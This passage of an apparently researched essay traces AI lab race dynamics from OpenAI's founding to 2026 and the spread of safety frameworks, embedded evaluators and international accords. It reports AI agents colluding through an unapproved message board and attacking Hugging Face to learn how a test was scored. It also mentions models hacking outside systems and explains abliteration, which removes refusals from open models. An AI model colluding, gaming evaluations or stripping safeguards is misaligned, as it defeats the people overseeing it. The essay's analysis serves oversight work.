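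A month later Altman wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". He also suggested holding back a letter about regulation until the new laboratory was under way, and Musk agreed. This meant they would start building before asking for rules, but it wasn't necessarily cynical, because Altman expected the letter to win more support for regulation once it was out.

Testifying in April 2026, Musk traced OpenAI's origin to an argument with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who called him a "specieist" for putting humanity's survival above that of AI. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*, report that he wanted a "counterpoint" to a company that had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent". His emails from the time support this. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that a DeepMind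 win would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He worried at least as much about who would control AI as about whether anyone could control it. DeepMind's founders had hoped that a clear lead would give them time to be careful, but Musk thought the lead itself was dangerous.

On 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI announced its plans, Altman told Musk he had just heard that its rival DeepMind would make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" the next day. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. By February Musk was telling his colleagues to hire the best people and give the company "a high sense of urgency". He added that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors", recommending as a policy what American officials had done by mistake when they overestimated Soviet missiles.

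OpenAI's founding started a bidding war for researchers. That isn't in itself a race, and these emails don't show DeepMind cutting back on precautions. Moving a researcher between laboratories may not speed up the field much either. But high salaries attract more people into a field, and each laboratory then had to show results to keep its researchers. Musk wanted OpenAI to achieve something significant within six to nine months so that key talent would "sit up and take notice".

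### The need for capital

Musk thought from the start that the project needed more money than its founders had planned. In November 2015 he told them to announce $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He eventually gave about $38 million.

In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, whom Musk had helped recruit from Google, explained why the sum mattered. He argued that the basic ideas behind neural networks had been right for decades and had only needed faster computers. He estimated that the research group Google Brain had around 100,000 of the chips used to train them, while Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. If breakthroughs came from faster hardware, a small nonprofit couldn't be a counterweight to Google for long.

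The founders began discussing a for-profit company, but the talks broke down over control. That September, Sutskever and his co-founder Greg Brockman told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that they had all founded OpenAI to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which they worried Hassabis might create. Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying.

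In January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who ran AI at Tesla, wrote to Musk that OpenAI was burning cash and couldn't raise enough to compete seriously with Google. If it kept publishing its research anyway, it "might in fact be making things worse", because Google could copy any advance almost at once and use it on a larger scale. This is an early description of how a careful entrant can speed up the rival it wants to restrain. Karpathy and Musk concluded that OpenAI should grow by attaching itself to Tesla, and they don't seem to have considered publishing less and staying small.

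Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. That December, four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he said its chance of being relevant beside Google without a dramatic change was "0%. Not 1%". He said it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

In March 2019 OpenAI created a company controlled by its nonprofit. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would own anything beyond that. In a draft of the announcement that Altman sent to Musk, OpenAI said it had not been able to raise enough money as a nonprofit. It expected to work out how to make money "only once we've created safe AGI", apart from income that wouldn't distract it. It also said it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors got nothing, to avoid a race that made safety hard to prioritise. OpenAI began selling access to its models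 in 2020, and at the end of March 2026 it said it was worth $852 billion, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk testifies against OpenAI, seeking Sam Altman's ouster* (2026).

Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise the money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). That is probably true for an organisation that wanted to build AGI before Google, but it isn't true of safety research in general, much of which costs far less. OpenAI needed billions because it had chosen to be a counterweight to Google, and it raised them from investors who expected products.

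### What the trial settled

Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in 2024 and later argued in court that they had "stolen a charity" by turning OpenAI into a business. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company, that he had wanted to own more than half of it, and that he cared mainly about beating Google.

On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the advisory verdict and dismissed his claims. Goldman (2026) notes in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure. Musk said he would appeal.

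The emails are therefore much more informative than the verdict. They are also better evidence of the founders' motives than the testimony, since by 2026 Musk owned a competitor and both sides had a lot of money at stake. But the people who selected them were trying to win a lawsuit or an argument about it. Some of the testimony is useful because it concerns specific decisions. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, claimed Altman had said one model, GPT-4 Turbo, didn't need to go before the company's deployment safety board, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. If she is right, a company founded for safety skipped a precaution, though this doesn't show that it did so because of a rival.

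### Anthropic and the launch of ChatGPT

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 for the safety reasons set out earlier in the case for building first. They meant to improve on OpenAI, where Amodei had helped lead the work on GPT-3. Concern about AI risk directly funded another frontier developer. Astral Codex Ten notes that Anthropic raised $580 million, mostly from people in the rationalist and effective altruist movements convinced by its safety-conscious pitch.

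Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* that it trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. This initial restraint may not have slowed anyone. *The Atlantic* reported in November 2023 that word had spread inside OpenAI that Anthropic was developing a chatbot, and that OpenAI's leaders told employees in November 2022 to launch one within weeks. That chatbot, ChatGPT, came out on 30 November. The report relied on unnamed employees, and OpenAI's leaders also wanted to learn how people would use such a system. Still, the report is the most direct evidence that a careful entrant hurried a rival, even though the entrant had kept its product private.

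Google's response is better documented. The *New York Times* reported in December 2022 that Google's managers had declared a "code red". In January 2023 it described an internal presentation in which Google planned more than 20 new AI products that year. Google also said there that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take in releasing AI, and set out a "green lane" to speed up ethics reviews of products. It announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and merged Google Brain with DeepMind in April. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had wanted Google to react. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted "people to know that we made them dance".

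Within about two months of a rival's launch, Google was planning to loosen its safety reviews, which comes very close to the definition of a race. The timing suggests that Google was defending its search business, which ChatGPT threatened, rather than acting on a sudden fear of losing a contest for AGI. Google had known for seven years that OpenAI wanted to build AGI, and in that time it competed for researchers but kept its most capable chatbots from the public.

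### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Musk responded to OpenAI's success by founding another company. In March 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a pause, about two weeks after incorporating xAI in Nevada. In an interview the next month he described his plan as a third option beside OpenAI and Google. He argued that an AI that mainly wanted to understand the universe would be unlikely to destroy humans, because they are an interesting part of it. xAI released its chatbot, Grok, that November. During the trial, Gonzalez Rogers said that "despite these risks" Musk was "creating a company that is in the exact same space".

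Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, as its Superalignment team was breaking up, and founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy the next month. They said the company's only product would be a safe superintelligence, so that product cycles and short-term commercial pressure wouldn't interfere with safety. This was a fairly clear criticism of OpenAI. But they planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. They raised $1 billion within three months. In 2025 Gross left for Meta, which had reportedly tried to buy the company.

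Nobody has shown that either company made other developers take less care over safety. By then the industry was already moving quickly, and one more competitor probably changed it less than OpenAI had. They mainly added to the demand for chips and researchers.

### Started, or brought forward?

Astral Codex Ten argues that OpenAI couldn't claim to be avoiding a race because its creation "probably started a race (against DeepMind)". A reader of the email archive agrees that DeepMind had no real competition before then. Another reader concludes that people should accept that AI will come but shouldn't hasten it themselves. Whether OpenAI was the second competitor matters a great deal if the race models are right, because in most of them the second competitor does far more damage than later ones. DeepMind had some competition in 2015, since Facebook also had a large AI laboratory and was bidding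 for the same researchers, but few of DeepMind's competitors were openly trying to build AGI.

The alternative is that OpenAI brought forward a race that was coming anyway, because somebody was going to sell a chatbot once one worked well enough for ordinary people to want it. Much of the necessary work happened at Google, whose researchers invented the transformer in 2017 and presented a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT. Two of the people behind Google's chatbots, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left when the company wouldn't release the chatbots. Their start-up, Character.AI, which had no particular safety mission, opened its own chatbot to the public in September 2022, two months before OpenAI did. Computing power was also getting cheaper every year, and Karpathy observed in 2018 that the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s.

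OpenAI's largest contribution was to show that a much bigger model would be much more useful. GPT-3, which it published in 2020, was more than 100 times as large as its predecessor. Google had far more chips and could have tried this first, but didn't. That is good evidence that OpenAI sped up AI development, though others would probably have noticed the same opportunity before long. A speedup of a year or two seems more plausible than a decade, but nobody has a good way to measure it. Astral Codex Ten once asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to get superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to get it in 2044. The dates were made up, and the post acknowledged that the real gap might be thirty years, which would completely change the answer.

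In February 2023, OpenAI defended an early start by arguing that if powerful AI arrives sooner, there will be less spare computing power available for it to use, so progress will be slower and people will have more time to adapt. This could be right if AI companies don't affect how fast the supply of chips grows. After ChatGPT, however, those companies and their investors spent enormous sums on building more chips and data centres, so the early start helped to create the computing power that OpenAI had expected to be missing.

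Musk testified that he would have founded a nonprofit to develop safe AI "with or without" Altman and Brockman. He may be exaggerating his own importance, but if it's true, there would have been a counterweight to Google even without the real OpenAI, though perhaps not without the alarm about Google. Goertzel (2026) recalls in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* briefly alarmed Musk and other prominent people in 2014, after which Musk turned to building AGI himself. So warnings probably contributed to OpenAI's founding, though they can't explain the later investment.

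The five companies are also far from independent tests. Sutskever went from Google to OpenAI to Safe Superintelligence, Amodei went from OpenAI to Anthropic, and Musk helped found two of the five. Without OpenAI, at least two of the later three would not have existed in a similar form. There is also no comparison group. The list leaves out safety-minded people who decided against founding a company, and nobody can observe how the 2010s would have gone without DeepMind. Researchers also leave big companies to start rivals for reasons other than safety, as happened with Character.AI, so some of these foundings may be what normally happens in a profitable new industry.

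The record is good evidence on narrower points. Founders who distrust the leading company do start new ones, often saying that the last careful company wasn't careful enough. Established rivals raised salaries in response to a new laboratory and changed their safety reviews in response to a popular product. This suggests a careful entrant does much less harm while it does only research. But OpenAI's need for capital made that hard to sustain, and Anthropic's chatbot may have hurried OpenAI even though Anthropic hadn't released it.

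### The turn towards slowing in 2026

By 2026 many of the people who had joined the race wanted a way to slow it. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes pre-trial testimony from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said Hassabis had told him of similar concerns "that they were in a race that they couldn't pull out of". Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that on 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making companies more open and spreading power among more companies and countries.

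The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* came out the same month. Its 1,171 signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Amodei. The statement warned that automated research could advance capabilities faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It asked only for the means to slow down later, which probably helped it attract so many signatures. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government. Anthropic endorsed the statement as a company.

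METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face and reported in August that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had been communicating through an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seemed aimed mainly at learning how OpenAI scored the test, not at stealing the answers. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI had trained models for months while they had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and discovered this only after the attack. He says the episode left many people far more alarmed about the models and how closely companies supervised them.

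Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He said he had changed his mind about speed for two reasons, the attack and how much AI was now accelerating its own development. He rejected the idea that the attack was one company's failure, since similar but less serious incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. He wanted outside evaluators placed inside companies, and he wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult, so he thought it would need government support. After that, he wanted democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones, though he recognised that compliance would be hard to verify.

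Goertzel reports that Altman and Musk quickly supported the essay, Hassabis supported it more cautiously, and the White House objected. Leaders of four companies founded partly to counter one another now favoured slowing down together. This supports the idea that they feel trapped in the race, but endorsing an essay requires very little of them.

Anthropic took the first measurable step on 30 November, when it announced a training delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic is postponing pretraining by at least six weeks, mainly to make the model's weights more secure and improve its alignment, and that no security incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait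 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable. For the whole industry, he suggested a legally required waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days.

In the AI Futures Project's model, however, Lifland reports that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The two assessments are compatible, since six weeks can use up a large part of Anthropic's lead while giving the world almost no extra time.

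According to the same model, the waiting periods would cause longer delays if companies kept to them throughout the period when AI takes over AI research. A 14-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A 60- to 90-day wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland says these estimates are very uncertain, and the estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model.

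Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days almost absurd. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when he needs to stop. Waiting 14 days per model generation would add only twelve weeks even if there were six more generations between the start of self-improvement and dangerous AI, which Häggström considers optimistic. Lifland sees more value in the short waits because they let companies practise the method, but he also wants a pause, followed by negotiations with China.

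Other critics object to the company as well as the numbers. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to lead the race to the top, pushing its rivals into both races. He thinks even the safest standard Anthropic has in mind is far from good enough, so he considers this a bad trade. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) objects to letting a company that is winning decide how fast everyone goes, though he believes Amodei is sincere. Karpf thinks the proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that it can revise them when they get in its way. He wrote in September that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay going public, and Anthropic listed its shares two months later.

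Karpf's objection is strongest against a common speed limit, which would tend to keep competitors in their current order, with Anthropic near the front. It's weaker against a delay that only Anthropic observes, because that gives its rivals six weeks to catch up. Amodei says he wants the law to set the pace too, and in November he proposed letting the government block dangerous training runs and releases. Karpf would trust such a law more if AI companies didn't design it, and he cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could already do much more to hold the companies liable for harm.

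## Whether later developers copied the safety practices of earlier ones

A careful company that draws new rivals into AI could partly make up for it if those rivals copied its safety practices. According to the argument from followers, they will. Enough is public about four practices to trace whether later developers copied them.

| Practice | Early adopter | Who followed, and how soon | What was lost |
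|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI after three months, Google DeepMind after eight, nine others by 2025 | Firm rules about when to stop |
| Published rules for a model's behaviour | Anthropic, May 2023 | OpenAI after a year | Little, but few others followed |
| Filters against help with biological weapons | Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI after two months | Little at OpenAI |
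| Evaluators working inside the company | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI after one month | Employee-like access |

Adoption dates alone don't show that one company copied another. A company that imitates a leader should act soon after it, in similar terms, and without other pressure to do so. Companies responding to the same law, customers or scandal should all act at about the same time, including those with little interest in the leader.

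### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a document in which a company states what it will do when a model reaches a dangerous capability. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023, drawing on ideas from the nonprofit now called METR. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework on 18 December. Both had the same basic structure, requiring the company to test for listed dangers and strengthen its safeguards as the results got worse. OpenAI's also allowed further development only if safeguards kept the risk below the "critical" level.

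That looks like imitation, but pressure from the British government may also have contributed. Before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the government asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies, including how they would handle growing capabilities. A week before the summit, OpenAI announced that it was working on its framework.

Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, four days before another summit opened in Seoul. This first version was much more tentative than Anthropic's. It described safeguards that might be appropriate at each level, and Google aimed to implement it by early 2025.

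In Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish their own frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and four more joined later. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published in the first half of February 2025. The deadline explains the timing, since companies that were simply learning from Anthropic would hardly have finished within days of each other. But Anthropic influenced what they wrote, because the Seoul commitments had turned its approach of setting thresholds and matching safeguards to them into a template.

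By METR's count, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework by 2025. METR found that the 12 frameworks shared many elements, such as capability thresholds, protection for model weights and conditions for halting deployment. But the frameworks didn't all cover the same dangers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had thresholds for AI that automates AI research, while Meta's February 2025 framework covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. xAI's first version was a draft for unspecified future systems.

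Stelling and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the same 12 documents on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so even the top scorer could have improved considerably by copying others. The most common gaps included numerical limits on acceptable risk and clear capability thresholds for pausing development. The frameworks agreed much more about testing than about when to pause development. The grades depend on the chosen criteria and apply to documents, which can be better or worse than a company's conduct.

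Exceptions to safety commitments also spread. In October 2024, Anthropic added a provision that let it lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Six months later, OpenAI similarly allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. Both companies attached conditions, such as acknowledging the change publicly. But such exceptions weaken a framework just when rivals are careless, and Anthropic later loosened its commitments further by dropping its pledge to pause.

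California, New York and the EU have since written safety frameworks into law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also requires large frontier developers to publish one. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. They can comply by following a code of practice from July 2025, which includes writing a framework. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, though the Act still applies to Meta.

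These laws apply to companies that would never have copied Anthropic voluntarily. But they mostly let companies set their own thresholds, so a developer with a fairly weak framework can still comply.

### Written rules for a model's behaviour

It's harder to tell which developer first published rules for how a model should behave. In September 2022, DeepMind described Sparrow, an experimental chatbot trained to follow 23 written rules. OpenAI released part of its instructions for the people who rated ChatGPT's answers in February 2023, after complaints that the chatbot was politically biased. That May, Anthropic published Claude's constitution, a list of principles that it used directly in training. Some of the principles were adapted from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and some from Sparrow's rules.

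OpenAI's Model Spec followed in May 2024 and explained, in far more detail than OpenAI had published before, how a model should weigh instructions from the company, businesses and users. In February 2025 OpenAI gave up its copyright in the text so that anyone could reuse it. Anthropic did the same in January 2026 with the document that replaced its list of principles, a long explanation of the values and judgement it wanted Claude to have. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and dropped much of its detailed guidance on style. Its reason was that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, which is similar to the reason Anthropic gave in January.

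The two companies therefore seem to have influenced each other, and Anthropic was sometimes the borrower. They may also have reached the same conclusion separately, since anyone who trains a model on hundreds of specific rules will find cases that the rules don't cover. Customer demand was probably another cause, because businesses that build products on a model want to know what it will refuse to do, and users want to know whether an odd answer was intended.

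The practice spread less among other developers. At the end of 2025 neither Google nor Meta had published anything comparable in detail. Meta had more than 200 pages of internal rules, but the public learned about them in August 2025 because Reuters obtained a copy. In May 2025 xAI began publishing the standing instructions for its chatbot Grok, which were much shorter than a constitution. It was responding to a scandal a few days earlier, when an unauthorised change made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

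### Evaluators inside the company

Outside testing of frontier models goes back to at least March 2023, when the group that became METR reported on GPT-4 and Claude. Evaluators usually received a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Some developers went further for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, sharing their most capable internal models, the models' raw written reasoning, and private information about how they used and monitored the models.

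The attack on Hugging Face strengthened the case for going further. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside the company before anyone outside sees it, and it may behave differently when it recognises a test. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which evaluators can't examine by questioning a model.

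On 12 September, Amodei promised to place evaluators inside Anthropic, an idea he took partly from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes his promise as a response to Anthropic's. This is the clearest case of imitation among the four practices. Both companies were thinking about evaluators because of the attack, but Altman took the standard of employee-level access from Amodei.

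Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors. A comparison of three of the five arrangements shows that their terms are quite different.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
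| Team and length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like | Limited to agreed questions about whether models work against their developers | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Company's power over the report | No veto, but it can redact non-public information | It can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | It can request redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about internal-only models |
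| What the evaluator may disclose about its limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether the findings depended on it | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused |

OpenAI's other two assessors are METR and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good answers, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work, though he welcomes the help.

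Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access "is not comparable to" an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides each request for more access. Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. That rule could prevent misunderstandings, but it also makes it harder to report something an employee mentions that the company would rather not confirm. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

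OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, which it had signed after Altman's earlier pledge, and didn't mention the pledge. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that OpenAI is retreating from that stronger promise, although he hopes the pilot will lead to more. There is some reason for that hope, since Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment for early 2027, and Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the OpenAI board committee that oversees safety.

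Anthropic's terms are better, but they don't guarantee that the public learns much. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This may well be a good reason, but it means that competition limits even the most open arrangement, because the evidence that would let outsiders check a conclusion about AI progress could also help rivals advance.

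### What followers left behind

Some developers have copied earlier developers' methods for making models capable much more closely than they have copied their safeguards. OpenAI showed a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on many mathematics and programming problems. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body, tested an updated R1 using a common trick for getting around safeguards. The model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. The agency may be biased, since its government wants American AI to win, but the gap is very large.

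DeepSeek knew how to make a model refuse, since its models avoid subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, in line with Chinese rules on what chatbots may say. Training from human feedback and related methods spread widely because they make models useful, and each developer then decides which requests its models should refuse. The law predicted those choices better than the example of earlier companies did.

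Cooperation with evaluators has also spread unevenly. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models' ability to act on their own, published between March 2023 and September 2026. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with developers, and all 12 cover models from OpenAI, Anthropic or both. The other three cover DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen, which METR tested after release without the companies' involvement. The list doesn't cover all cooperation, since xAI has also given METR access, but the published partnerships are still concentrated in the two companies that started them.

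Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are a harder problem for the argument from followers. Even if the developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, anyone with the weights can undo that training. In 2023 researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 by training it a little further.

A newer method, called abliteration, doesn't need further training. The user records the model's internal activity as it reads harmful requests and as it reads harmless ones, then calculates the average difference. This gives a direction in the model's activity associated with refusing. The user then edits the weights so the model can no longer produce activity in that direction, and the model stops refusing most requests. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that removing a single direction was enough in 13 open chat models, with little loss of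 ability.

Safety work on a first design may not carry over to its copies. A copy of the weights keeps all of the model's skill, but the new owner can remove its refusals. Safeguards outside the weights, such as screening users' requests, aren't included when someone downloads the model.

### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading because President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page document has "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding",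 but Gan notes that it has no penalties and no limit on speed.

The Accord extended a weaker promise of outside evaluation to companies that had not joined Amodei's pledge. Its signatories promised only to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, without a set level of access. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. Fortune notes in Desai (2026), *Schellman CEO*, that her firm sells the kind of accredited assessment she discusses. Her question is still a good one, because a company that can choose both its auditor and the auditor's access can make an audit easy to pass.

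Shared pressure explains the Accord better than imitation does. Basu describes it as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Congress was also considering rules, and a June draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) included a section on independent audits three months before Amodei's pledge. Companies facing both a scandal and a possible law had good reason to sign a voluntary agreement. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, described the Accord as companies "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called it only "a start".

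The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The published lists of signatories differ. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. The extra countries may have joined later, since the call was still open to new signatories (*Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, Anadolu Ajansı, 2026). Neither list includes the United States, China, Google or Meta, although the American Treasury secretary took part in the discussions.

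Developers that signed the declaration agreed to disclose known risks and to have ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Covering training and internal use is useful after a year in which agents caused trouble before release. The developers also acknowledged the risk of people removing safeguards from open models, specifically naming abliteration, but didn't commit to any particular remedy. They promised to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets in a few evaluators on its own terms could comply without changing anything. Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak, and that it sets no shared risk limits.

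The promise of outside evaluation therefore became weaker as more companies made it, partly because a joint declaration has to suit its least willing signatory. Even the weak texts did not get every company to sign. Google and Meta signed the Accord but not the Paris Call.

### Cheap practices and costly ones

Later developers copied safety documents most readily. A few people can write a framework in some months, it gives up no revenue, and regulators, journalists and job applicants can all see whether a company has one. Embedded evaluators cost little, but they can see trade secrets and publish embarrassing findings. OpenAI copied the idea within weeks but gave its evaluators much less access. Rules about stopping are the most expensive, and companies most often left these vague, qualified them or dropped them.

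The filters against biological weapons are an exception. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4, including classifiers, which are separate models that check conversations and block help with making such weapons. An earlier version Anthropic tested made a model about 24% more expensive to run, though Anthropic later made the method cheaper. In July OpenAI applied similar protections to ChatGPT agent, the first system it treated as having "high" capability in biology. xAI released Grok 4 that month without a safety report and published one in August.

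OpenAI probably wasn't just copying Anthropic. Its own framework required stronger safeguards at that level, and its models had reached it at about the same time. The filters also inconvenience very few paying customers. So a framework that takes little effort to write can later lead to a safeguard that takes moderate effort, at least when the company has said clearly what should trigger it. This favours early frameworks, even though much of their content was weak.

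The competition for staff that Amodei relies on also favours visible practices, and he thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Mowshowitz likes this pressure but worries that it can mislead companies. A candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic may cite a practice because Anthropic values it, and a rival may then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits.

Visible practices are also easier to trace, so they may seem to spread better than they do. If Google quietly adopted one of Anthropic's methods for monitoring agents, nobody outside the company would know. But this is unlikely to explain the pattern for stopping rules, because a company with a strict one would have good reason to publicize it.

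The history of frameworks suggests that a careful company's example matters most when governments adopt it. Summits and laws led companies that had shown little interest in following Anthropic to adopt frameworks, and Anthropic's policy became the model for a California statute in only two years. The statute requires developers to publish a framework and follow it, but the framework doesn't have to include any condition under which they must stop.

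## Whether early safety research helped with the systems that arrived

Most of the safeguards that AI companies have copied from one another appeared after language models became useful. The argument for starting early depends on older research, done when people had to guess what the systems would look like. If Ord is right about nearsightedness, much of that research should have turned out to be irrelevant. Two research programmes from the 2010s make a reasonable test. Both groups worried that a machine would pursue the wrong goal very effectively. One studied the mathematics of a perfect reasoner, while the other tried to get people's preferences into ordinary machine learning.

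### The mathematics of idealised agents

Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI writes that it switched from trying to speed up AI to working on alignment around 2003, after Yudkowsky stopped believing that a more intelligent machine would automatically be more moral. In 2013 it made a programme called Agent Foundations its main work.

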